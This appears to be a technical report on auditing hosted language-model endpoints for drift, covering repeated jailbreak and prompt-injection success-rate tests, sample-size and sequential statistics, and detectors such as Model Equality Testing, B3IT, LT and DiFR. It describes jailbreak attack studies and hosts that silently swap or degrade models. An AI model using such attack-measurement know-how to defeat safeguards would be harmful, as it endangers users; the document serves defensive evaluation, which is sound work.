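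Wu and colleagues tested DeepSeek models through DeepSeek's official service and six outside hosts. They first sent each service the same 12 prompts many times and compared the distribution of its replies with that of the official service. The official service scored about zero against itself, as expected. The six outside hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and all six differences were statistically significant.

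They then had each route write 20 sequences of 500 tokens and compared how improbable each sequence was under the official model with what that model's own probabilities would predict. The host StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of all seven routes but the second-largest maximum. This pattern would fit a service that usually matches the official model but sometimes departs from it. With only 20 sequences per route, a couple of unusual runs could also produce it by chance.

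The theory is more convincing than the evidence for intermittent faults. Most routes had only one window of repeated prompts, so the study doesn't estimate A or X(m) directly. Wu and colleagues did repeat that test on four batches from the host DigitalOcean, and the scores stayed between 0.12 and 0.15, which looks more like a steady difference from the official service than an occasional one. None of the tests measured safety, and a significant difference doesn't show whether a host changed the weights, the number format or something else.

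### What a fingerprint can identify

Leong could separate GPT-4.1's two deletion rates only because the responses included fingerprints. Leong recorded none in one of the August campaigns, so nobody can sort its 2,414 GPT-4.1-mini trials by server.

Most testers can't do this kind of sorting. Of the hosted models Leong tested, only OpenAI's returned a useful code, and Google's and Anthropic's had no equivalent. OpenAI's newer interface doesn't return the code either.

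Where fingerprints are available, they can be used to compare groups of responses to the same prompts under the same settings. If two groups have different fingerprints and their success rates differ by more than chance would explain, then systems with different behaviour were probably answering under the same name. The fingerprints don't identify the weights, hardware or safety filters behind either group.

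Even responses with the same code may come from different conditions. Anthropic's third bug depended partly on batch size, so a code that described only the server's configuration would have stayed the same whether or not the bug occurred.

The model name in a response is no more reliable, since the host sets it. Wu and colleagues recommend saving such details as evidence without treating them as proof. Token counts exposed the false Maverick because Llama and Gemma divide text differently, but they can't distinguish models that divide it the same way. Parikh requested Mistral Small 3.2 from Mistral's own API and found that the answers were closer to a later Mistral release in two of three runs. The two releases produce identical token counts, so it remains unclear whether Mistral was serving the newer model under the older name.

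## Designing a drift test from repeated runs of the same prompts

An outsider who can't identify the server behind a response can still test whether an endpoint's behaviour has changed. The tester sends the same prompts many times on different dates and checks whether the results differ more than they would if the endpoint hadn't changed.

### Why one run per prompt is too few

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each resulting prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. A judge model scored the responses from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five had scores at both ends of the scale, so chance alone can turn a refusal into full compliance on those prompts.

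In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), four open-weight models answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A single response drawn at random had the same label as the majority of the 20 in 92.4% of cases. Agreement rose to 95.0% with three responses and 97.8% with ten.

Some of this disagreement comes from temperature, because the 20 responses were sampled at four different settings. But even at temperature 0, 9.5% of prompts got more than one label. The judge may also have caused some of the variation. Two judge models agreed 91.7% of the time according to Larsen's abstract, and 89.0% according to the body of the paper. By either figure, the judges disagreed at least as often as a single response differed from the majority label.

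Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, which is enough to label most prompts correctly. A drift test looks for a change in the overall success rate, and errors on single prompts partly cancel in that average. Running 140 prompts once each can therefore reveal a change about as well as running 28 prompts five times each. Repeats help the tester find out which prompts changed. If a prompt succeeds half the time in both windows, there is a 25% chance that a single run in each will show a failure and then a success, but only about a 0.1% chance that five runs in each will show five failures and then five successes.

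### Choosing the prompts

The test should contain three types of prompt. Harmful prompts that the endpoint nearly always refuses can reveal a weaker safeguard. Harmless prompts can reveal excessive refusal or an inability to do the task. Borderline prompts, which succeed perhaps 20% to 80% of the time, are the most sensitive to small changes.

If an update multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.65 on every prompt, a prompt that had succeeded 50% of the time would succeed 62% of the time, and one that had succeeded 2% of the time would succeed 3.3% of the time. A tester would need about 260 runs per window to detect the first change and about 2,550 to detect the second, according to the power calculation below.

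Borderline prompts may not cover the risks that matter most. The least stable prompts in Larsen's test were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, and a change in responses to them might not extend to requests about weapons or fraud.

The tester can find borderline prompts by running a larger pool in a pilot, but should then discard the pilot's results. A prompt with a true rate of 10% might succeed in 3 of 10 pilot runs and enter the battery as borderline. Its rate would probably fall in the next batch, and the tester could mistake the fall for an improvement. Kaplan saw a similar effect after choosing a category of questions because it had shown a large drop in a preliminary run. The drop was about 18 percentage points at first and 12 with newly written questions.

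A drift test needs a separate result for each type of prompt, because an overall score can hide a large drop in one of them. In Kaplan's preliminary run, one category fell by 18 points, but the overall score across all seven fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

Once the prompt set is final, the tester keeps it unchanged. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also uses a fixed prompt set, but compares whole distributions of responses instead of success rates.

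### Collecting a batch

A reasonable battery has 28 prompts of each type. Running each prompt five times gives 140 runs per type and 420 calls per batch. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, assumes an average price of half a cent per call. At that price a batch costs about $2, though long conversations and long reasoning would cost more.

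The tester shuffles all 420 calls into one queue, because if the harmful prompts all ran first and the harmless ones last, a change of server halfway through would affect only one type. Leong used this design for the next-day repeat of the prompt-injection experiment. About four of its 80 comparisons would have shown a clear difference by chance alone, and only one did. But many of the rates were near zero and had little room to vary, so this is only moderate evidence of stability from one day to the next.

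For each call, the tester saves:

- the time, the model name requested and the model name returned
- the backend fingerprint, if there is one
- every setting sent with the request
- the full response, its token count and the reason it ended
- any error message, with filter blocks marked separately from network failures

Saving the full response matters because a later check may need any part of it. Leong's original reflection experiment saved only the first 200 characters of each response. When the keyword judge's reliability was questioned, none of the keywords appeared in the saved text of the 147 responses in question, so Leong had to run the experiment again.

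A drift test should keep refusals in the data. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) excludes them along with API errors. That may suit a study of how wording varies, but refusals are one of the outcomes a safety test measures. The tester can return calls that failed for network reasons to random positions in the queue. Calls blocked by a filter should stay in the results under their own label, since the filter is part of the served system.

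### Two batches close together, then a later one

Before looking for drift, the tester runs the full set of prompts twice within a few hours. The difference between the two runs indicates how much results vary when the endpoint has probably not changed.

Leong's three usable sessions with GPT-4.1-mini on 14 August 2026 give a baseline of this kind, with deletion rates of 98.7%, 97.3% and 98.9%. If the true rate was the same in all three, differences at least this large would arise more than half the time (p ≈ 0.57), so there is no sign of variation beyond chance. A drop from their combined rate of 386 deletions in 393 to 140 in 150 in a later session would be hard to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.01).

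This baseline applies only to that attack and endpoint. The success rate measured in a 150-run session has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points when the true rate is 98% and 4.1 points when it is 50%, so the same model's results could vary much more on borderline prompts.

Two batches taken close together can't reveal variation over days. *The Dice Roll Method* found stable results over a 36-minute run but describes that as a weak test of drift. Running one batch a day for a week gives a better baseline. With 140 runs per batch and a 5% success rate, sampling alone gives the daily rates a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the observed standard deviation is 4 points, something besides sampling is causing variation, and the tester should use 4. A later batch would then have to differ from the week's average by about 10 points to count as unusual.

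To check for drift, the tester reruns the saved script after a week or a month. If the responses carry fingerprints, the tester compares the two periods within each fingerprint as well as overall, because a shift of traffic between servers can alone change the overall rate. This works only for fingerprints that appear often in both periods. With 14 runs per fingerprint in each period, the success rate would have to rise from 0% to 36% for Fisher's exact test to give a p-value below 0.05.

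### How many runs a comparison needs

Let p₁ be the success rate in the first window and p₂ the rate in the second. The number of runs needed in each window is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance that an unchanged endpoint triggers a false alarm, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change of this size, at 80%. For a rise from 5% to 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 137 runs. A slightly more exact version gives 140, and Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, requires about 160.

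| First window | Second window | Runs needed in each window |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 49 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |

Halving the change roughly triples the number of runs in the second and third rows. Rare failures are the hardest to track. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. A tester who considers a missed decline worse than a false alarm can raise the power to 90%. Detecting the rise from 5% to 15% then takes about 190 runs.

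A count of zero also needs an interval. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in 150 independent runs is (1 − p)^150. The upper end of a 95% interval is usually the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%. Here that is about 2.4%, so 150 failures don't rule out a success rate that high.

Finding no successes in either window also doesn't show that nothing changed. After 0 successes in 150, the tester would need at least 6 in the next 150 to get a p-value below 0.05 from Fisher's exact test, so the test would usually miss an increase in the true success rate from 0.1% to 2%.

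### One judge and one control

After the last batch, the tester has one judge score every response from every window, in shuffled order and without dates. An open-weight judge on the tester's own computer is best because nobody else can update it. If the judge is a hosted model, scoring everything in one session at least prevents an update to the judge between windows from affecting only the scores for later windows.

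*Who Drifted* (2026) describes another safeguard for continuous monitoring, in which the judge also scores a set of anchor items so that the tester can distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the system. This is useful when the tester can't wait until the end to score everything.

A judge's mistakes can make a real change look smaller, even when the same judge scores both versions of a model. Kaplan argues that the mistakes cancel in this case, which is right when nothing has changed. But take a judge that catches 80% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. If the true success rate rises from 5% to 15%, the measured rate rises from 8.75% to 16.25%. The 10-point change appears as 7.5 points, and detecting it takes about 300 runs per window instead of 140.

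Collecting more data reduces ordinary random error more than improving the judge does. Kaplan's judge gave the same label to 98.5% of replies when it scored them a second time, and it contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

The tester also needs to run the same battery, with the same software, on an open-weight model with known weights as a control. Leong calls such models stationary anchors and records checksums of their weights. If the control's results change, the tester should suspect the test software, the prompts or the judge before the vendor.

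A control that always refuses or always complies is a poor choice, because its success rate might not move even if the test had changed. Subtracting the control's change from the endpoint's change also adds noise. If both are equally noisy, the tester needs twice as many runs of each to keep the same precision.

A cheaper option is to run the control with greedy decoding and software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. On the same hardware, its responses should be identical in every window. Even one changed word would mean that something in the test set-up had changed, although the local control can't detect a problem at a gateway it doesn't use.

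### When prompts count as clusters

The calculations so far treat runs as independent, but five runs of one prompt tend to resemble each other. This can help or hurt, depending on the claim being tested.

For a claim about prompts outside the battery, repeats add less information than new prompts do. If m prompts each have k runs and the intraclass correlation is ρ, the mk runs are worth about

mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

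independent runs. For a claim about change on the same prompts, the clustering helps. Each prompt serves as its own baseline, so its fixed tendency to succeed or fail cancels when the tester subtracts one window from the other. Only the variation between runs of the same prompt remains, and the mk runs are worth about mk / (1 − ρ).

The table applies both formulas to four endpoints from Leong's experiment with 50 prompts and ten runs of each, ignoring failed calls.

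| Endpoint | ρ | Worth of 500 runs for new prompts | Worth of 500 runs for change on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.97 | 51 | 16,700 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.75 | 65 | 2,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.10 | 263 | 556 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.00 | 500 | 500 |

To benefit from the last column, the tester has to analyse the data by prompt. One way is to shuffle the labels "earlier" and "later" among the runs of each prompt, recalculate the overall difference and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

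Suppose one of 28 harmful prompts fails in all five runs in the first window and succeeds in all five in the second, while the other 27 never succeed. Of the 252 ways to divide that prompt's ten runs into two groups of five, only two give a difference this large, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. The endpoint's handling of that prompt has probably changed.

The result is much weaker evidence about other harmful prompts. To estimate an interval for the average change across such prompts, the tester draws a random sample of 28 prompts from the battery with replacement, calculates the average change, and repeats this many times. About 36% of these samples leave out the one prompt that changed, so the 95% interval includes zero.

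Resampling has to treat all the versions of a question as a single unit, because rewording a prompt doesn't make it independent of the original. Kaplan wrote each question in six ways and found that the similarity among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

### Testing every day

If a tester checks an unchanged endpoint daily for 30 days at the 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

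The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 30 tests then uses 0.05/30, or about 0.17%, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. This holds even if the tests are not independent, as when every day's batch is compared with the same baseline. But detecting a rise from 5% to 15% on a given day takes about 285 runs per window instead of 140. The tester must also decide in advance how many tests to run, and testing three types of prompt separately would raise the number from 30 to 90.

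A sequential test avoids fixing the number in advance. The tester keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every run. To look for a rise from 5% to 15%, the tester multiplies the score by 0.15/0.05, or 3, after each success and by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895, after each failure. If the success rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A score with this property is an example of an e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the rule for using one, which is to raise an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5% the threshold is 20, and the guarantee holds no matter how often the tester looks or when the tester decides to stop. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) includes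 a proof that a running product of this kind remains valid at any stopping time.

After 40 runs with 6 successes, for example, the score is 3^6 × 0.895^34, or about 17. A success on the next run triples it to about 50 and triggers the alarm. If the rate has risen to 15%, the alarm comes after an average of roughly 50 runs.

The method has conditions of its own:

- The tester must draw a prompt at random from the battery for each run, so that the chance of success doesn't depend on which prompts have already appeared.
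- The tester must know the baseline rate well. Seven successes in 140 runs give an average of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 10%, and the guarantee would then fail. A baseline of 1,000 runs or more is worth the expense.
- The score shrinks while nothing changes. After 100 runs at 5% it is typically about 0.006, and a rise to 15% at that point would take about 120 more runs to detect.

Restarting from 1 each month limits the last problem, but each month then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) takes a related approach, using simulation to set alarm thresholds that control the chance of any false alarm within a moving period.

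*Who Drifted* compared an e-process with a rolling z-test, which repeatedly applies an ordinary significance test to recent data. On two datasets with no drift, the z-test raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the sequences, while the e-process did so in no more than 3%. The sequences came from monitoring a judge rather than an endpoint, but the problem of repeated testing is the same. Endpoints also differ in how noisy they are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which monitored 189 endpoints every hour, flagged a change only if it was large both in absolute terms and relative to that endpoint's past variation.

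### Stating what the test could have missed

When a test finds no significant change, Kaplan recommends reporting the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors of the difference (the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used above). Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

With 30 questions about self-interest, Kaplan's minimum was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on and 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B. With 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points, so the part of the instrument closest to a jailbreak test was the least precise. Kaplan tested only two small open-weight models that had been deliberately fine-tuned, and the method has yet to be tried on a vendor's update to a hosted model.

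A second figure, the equivalence bound, shows how large a change in either direction would be consistent with the data. It is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval for the difference. If an attack succeeds in 7 of 140 runs in one window and 9 of 140 in the next, the difference is 1.4 points and the 90% interval runs from −3.1 to +6.0. The tester can report that any change was probably smaller than 6 points. This would reassure a customer who could tolerate a 10-point rise, but a customer with a 3-point limit would need more runs.

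In the same example, the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 × 2.8, or about 7.8 points. This is slightly too low, because results vary more as a low success rate rises. The earlier calculation gave 10 points for 140 runs. Kaplan computed these measures after the experiments, but a tester should choose the largest acceptable change beforehand, because it is easy to call any interval narrow enough after seeing it.

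### What each pattern of results leaves open

The table assumes that the tester has used one judge for all the batches and counted errors separately.

| Result | Causes it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The later batch differs from the baseline by no more than the baseline batches differ from each other | No change, or a change too small for the test to detect |
| The endpoint's rate changes and the control's doesn't | New weights, system prompt, filter or decoding defaults; a shift between servers; a change at a gateway |
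| The endpoint and the control change in the same direction | A change in the test software, the prompts or the judge; less likely, a vendor's change at the same time |
| The overall rate changes but the rate within each fingerprint doesn't | A shift of traffic between servers |
| The rate changes within one fingerprint | A change that the fingerprint doesn't record, such as a new filter; different batching or load |
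| Attacks succeed less often and the endpoint refuses more harmless prompts | A stricter filter or system prompt; more cautious weights |
| Attacks succeed less often and the endpoint fails at more harmless tasks without refusing | Lost ability, a broken tool or a shorter output limit |
| One prompt changes completely and the rest don't | A fix for that attack, a stored response, or a small change that tipped a near-tie |
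| No attack succeeds in either window | Strong safeguards, inability to do the task, or a success rate too low to measure |
| The rate changes and later returns to the baseline | A temporary fault, a trial on some accounts, an update that the vendor withdrew, or a false alarm |

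## Statistical tests for a changed endpoint

Running a full safety battery every hour would be expensive at about $2 a batch. Researchers have developed cheaper tests for any change in an endpoint's responses, usually with a few harmless prompts. Let P be the distribution of responses at baseline and Q the distribution later. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for the prompts in the test, and a small p-value is evidence that something in the served system has changed. The same tests can compare a host's responses with those of a trusted copy of the model.

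Which test to use depends on what the tester can access. Every endpoint returns text, and some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. If the weights are public, the tester can also run the model locally.

### Matching tokens by position

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use only text. The tester collects several responses to each prompt from P and from Q, then scores the similarity of every pair of responses with a function called a kernel. The distance between the two groups is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

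MMD = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

If P and Q are the same, responses from different groups should be as similar as responses from the same group, and the MMD should be close to zero.

The version that worked best uses the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two responses have the same token. Suppose the earlier responses to a prompt are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the later ones are "a cat sat" and "a dog sat". The two earlier responses match in two positions, as do the two later ones. Pairing each earlier response with each later one gives 2, 1, 1 and 0 matches, an average of 1. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1, or 2.

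The tester gets a p-value by shuffling the labels "earlier" and "later", as in the drift test. There are only three ways to split four responses into two pairs, and the real split gives the largest MMD, so the p-value is 1/3. That is the lowest p-value two pairs can give, so a usable test needs many more responses.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected ten responses per prompt. At the 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantised (their weights stored with fewer digits to save money) or watermarked (a hidden statistical pattern added to their text). The test also usually detected that Llama-3 8B had received a little extra training on code, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

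"Model Equality Testing" compared 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11 as different. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Together AI, which co-author Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says the company learned of the research only on publication.

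Matching by position makes the test sensitive to trivial changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral-7B failed the test in 100% of trials. The service was dropping the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. Restoring the space cut the failure rate to 21%.

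### Comparing embeddings

Stability Monitor, the system that *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes, first converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then computes the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between P and Q) − (average distance within P) − (average distance within Q)

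This test follows the same logic as the MMD but uses distances instead of similarities. Shuffling the labels again gives the p-value. Every few hours, the system sends 800 short requests and collects the responses as a new fingerprint. It combines the p-values over time using e-values, which also underlie the running score in the drift test. After an alarm, the newest fingerprint becomes the baseline.

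The developers tested the system on a model they hosted themselves. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantisation at the next fingerprint. It took 18 hourly fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

They also compared companies that host Kimi K2, whose weights are public. Over two days in November 2025, fingerprints from the same host were closer to each other than to those from any other host, so the test could identify which company was answering. That month, nearly every fingerprint from the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, triggered none. DeepInfra's servers, or the mixture of servers answering requests, may have kept changing. A constant mixture of different servers would not by itself explain the alarms, because successive fingerprints would sample the same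 mixture.

The developers give no false-alarm rate, though the month without alarms at Moonshot suggests it isn't very high. In December, another host, Parasail, confirmed the cause of an alarm: a machine had failed, and the company had moved the model to a different hardware provider.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of tokens needed by choosing prompts whose outputs are sensitive to very small changes in the model. Its method, B3IT, uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more candidates for the first output token are tied or almost tied for the highest score.

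If two tokens' scores differ by d and no other token is close, the chance of the higher-scoring one at temperature T is

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

Suppose an update moves d, the difference between the top two tokens' logits, from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the chance of sampling the favored token rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of responses to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few responses are enough. If one token had already been far ahead, it would appear every time before and after the update, and the test would not detect the change.

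Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and batching produce many of them. To find border inputs, the tester sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. To monitor an endpoint, the tester collects 50 baseline responses to each of five border inputs, then three new responses to each at every later check.

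B3IT averages over the five prompts the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Raising an alarm whenever one of the tied tokens stops appearing would be simpler but less reliable, because a prompt that splits evenly between two tokens gives three identical responses 25% of the time by chance. For such a prompt, the distance from the baseline is 0.5 when all three new responses agree and 0.17 when they divide two to one. The average reaches 0.5 by chance only if the three responses agree on each of the five prompts, which has a probability of 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

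Before they searched the 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues had begun monitoring 53 endpoints from an earlier list daily. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

B3IT has some practical limits. It can't work cheaply when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. Some newer endpoints also reject custom temperatures, as GPT-5.5's did in one of Leong's evaluations. After a change, the old border inputs may no longer be tied, and the tester may have to find new ones.

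### The log-probabilities of one token

An endpoint that returns log-probabilities makes the search for border inputs unnecessary, because the tester can see small shifts directly. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, called LT, sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output. The endpoint returns the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly between requests, so LT averages each token's value over several requests and computes

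S = average over tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|

If one token's mean moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, S is the average size of the two changes, (0.12 + 0.10)/2 = 0.11. Shuffling the labels tests whether this difference is larger than noise would produce.

LT's developers tested it on TinyChange, a benchmark they built by making small changes to the weights of five open-weight models. They report a ROC AUC of 0.915 for LT and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. ROC AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

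For more than four months in 2025, LT also ran hourly on 189 live endpoints from ten providers. It flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. LT flagged a change only when S rose above 1.0 and to at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Because this rule is strict, chance fluctuations are unlikely to explain most of the flags, but the developers don't know how many were real changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to share details, though one of those said it changes its systems regularly.

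LT flagged no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, including the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. This is some of the better evidence that dated snapshots keep their weights, but the monitoring covered only 6.9 endpoint-years in total. If large changes occurred 0.43 times per endpoint per year, the chance of seeing none would still be exp(−0.43 × 6.9), or about 5%.

Many testers can't use LT. Only 23% of the endpoints its developers could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

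### Checking a host against the model's weights

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues is for open-weight models. The tester sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the host once and runs each prompt 100 times on a local copy of the model. The tester then uses the local copy to score how surprising each response is. The score is the average logarithm of the tokens' ranks, where a token's rank is its place in the local copy's list of likely next tokens. A response made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.

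The tester then ranks the host's response among the 100 local ones. If it is more surprising than 73 of them, its rank is 0.73. If both systems are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the host runs a degraded version, the ranks may bunch towards one end. A standard test measures how far they are from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a dishonest host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. They averaged the test's power over shares of diverted requests from 0% to 100%. For 4-bit quantisation, the average power was between 0.39 and 0.64, higher in each case than that of Model Equality Testing. For 8-bit quantisation, it was only 0.05 to 0.13, so the test would usually miss the substitution.

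*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each response by using the random seed. Many serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, a local copy of the model can generate the same noise and recompute the totals. Suppose the local totals are 5.20 for "blue", 5.15 for "green" and 2.00 for "red". If the host returned "green", its total is only 0.05 below the highest, and rounding could explain the gap. If the host returned "red", the gap is 3.20, and something is probably wrong. The tester averages these gaps over many tokens.

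More than 98% of tokens match exactly when the host follows the agreed settings. DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed thousands to detect subtler changes. The tester must also decide which differences to tolerate, because one correct implementation of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed from the others about as much as a version with quantised working memory did.

At temperature 0 the method needs no seed, so Karvonen and colleagues could use it on five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and SiliconFlow matched the number formats they advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

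Outsiders can't use either method on closed models such as GPT or Claude. The vendors could use them to check their own servers.

### Detection, cost and false alarms

The table gives the papers' own figures. Yearly costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Access needed | Detection | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Median power 77.4%; ROC AUC 0.670 on TinyChange | $146 a year, or under $1 for one audit | Set at 5%; 8–14% for the same model on another processor |
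| Stability Monitor | Text | Four of five changes at the next fingerprint | 800 short requests per fingerprint | Not reported |
| B3IT | Text at temperature 0 | ROC AUC 0.90 on a later TinyChange | $2.20 a year | Not reported for live endpoints |
| LT | Log-probabilities | ROC AUC 0.915 on TinyChange | $0.14 a year | Not reported for live endpoints |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and reference weights | Average power 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit quantisation, 0.05–0.13 for 8-bit | 100 requests and 10,000 local responses | Set at 5%; 6–9% for the same model on another processor |
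| DiFR | Text, reference weights, and a shared seed or temperature 0 | ROC AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantisation | 300 output tokens and one local pass over them | Depends on the tester's threshold |

The yearly costs cover different amounts of testing. At the published token counts, $0.14 pays for one LT request an hour, so collecting the ten new responses for a full comparison takes ten hours. B3IT's $2.20 pays for all 15 of its requests every hour. A full LT comparison every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, so the two methods are closer in price than the listed costs. The $146 for Model Equality Testing, like LT's $0.14, pays for one response per prompt per hour, so the thousandfold difference between those two costs is a fair comparison.

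The detection figures are harder to compare. Model Equality Testing does much worse on TinyChange than in its own paper because many of the benchmark's changes are tiny. Chauvin and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 with adjusted settings on a later version of TinyChange, which had different models and changes, and reached a ROC AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. The same group built TinyChange, LT and B3IT, so an independent test would be useful.

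### A detected change may not affect robustness

LT measures an endpoint's responses to the letter "x", but the attack success rate depends on its responses to attacks. Jailbreak results from before an LT alarm may therefore still hold.

The two alarms with confirmed causes were of the same kind, but the changes behind them had different implications for safety. Parasail had moved a model to new hardware, which would not normally affect its safety training. Together AI had replaced one model with another, so an old safety result would no longer apply.

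Sensitive tests also detect changes that are too small to matter. In the B3IT example, the update changed the total variation distance by 0.5 at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it moved the token's probability by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Quantisation could have a similarly small effect on refusals. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with either a refusal token or a compliance token, and quantisation lowers the refusal token's logit lead by 0.1. If the lead was 5, the chance of a refusal at temperature 1 falls from 99.33% to 99.26%. If there was no lead, it falls from 50% to 47.5%. The change would hardly affect plain harmful requests but could matter for a jailbreak that already works half the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and quantisation could shift some logits much more or in the other direction.

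The closest real data are about coding. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks and found a moderate correlation (R² = 0.392). Some pairs had a large MMD but almost equal accuracy, often because both endpoints failed most tasks, but in different ways. The relationship could be stronger or weaker for jailbreaks.

Harmless prompts can reveal some changes that affect safety. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary conversations to detect both fine-tuning on harmful answers and hidden system prompts designed to jailbreak a model. They also detected fine-tuning on harmless instructions, so a tester could not tell from an alarm alone which kind of change had occurred.

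A distribution test can limit the possible change in robustness if the tester runs it on the attacks themselves. For any attack prompt x and a fixed judge,

|ASR_later(x) − ASR_earlier(x)| ≤ total variation distance between the later and earlier responses to x

If the total variation distance between the old and new response distributions is 3%, meaning that 3% of the probability has moved from some responses to others, the success rate can't change by more than 3 percentage points. The distance has to be measured over complete responses, because two systems can begin a response the same way and then diverge. Estimating it for long responses would take an impractical number of samples, so measuring the success rate directly is usually easier.

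### Changes that harmless prompts miss

An endpoint can also become more or less robust without triggering an alarm. Suppose a vendor adds a safety classifier that blocks prompt x with probability b(x), and P is the distribution of responses before the change. The new distribution is

Q(y | x) = (1 − b(x)) P(y | x) for every ordinary response y

and the remaining probability, b(x), goes to a block message. If the classifier never blocks any of the test's harmless prompts, b(x) is 0 for all of them, and Q equals P exactly. More samples would not help, because the test would raise an alarm only as often as it does on an unchanged endpoint. Meanwhile, if the classifier stopped 80% of the jailbreaks that used to work, an attack success rate of 20% would fall to 4%.

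The same is true when a vendor loosens a classifier, which is more dangerous for a customer who relies on an old safety result. For example, a test that sent only the letter "x" would probably find little or no difference between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards.

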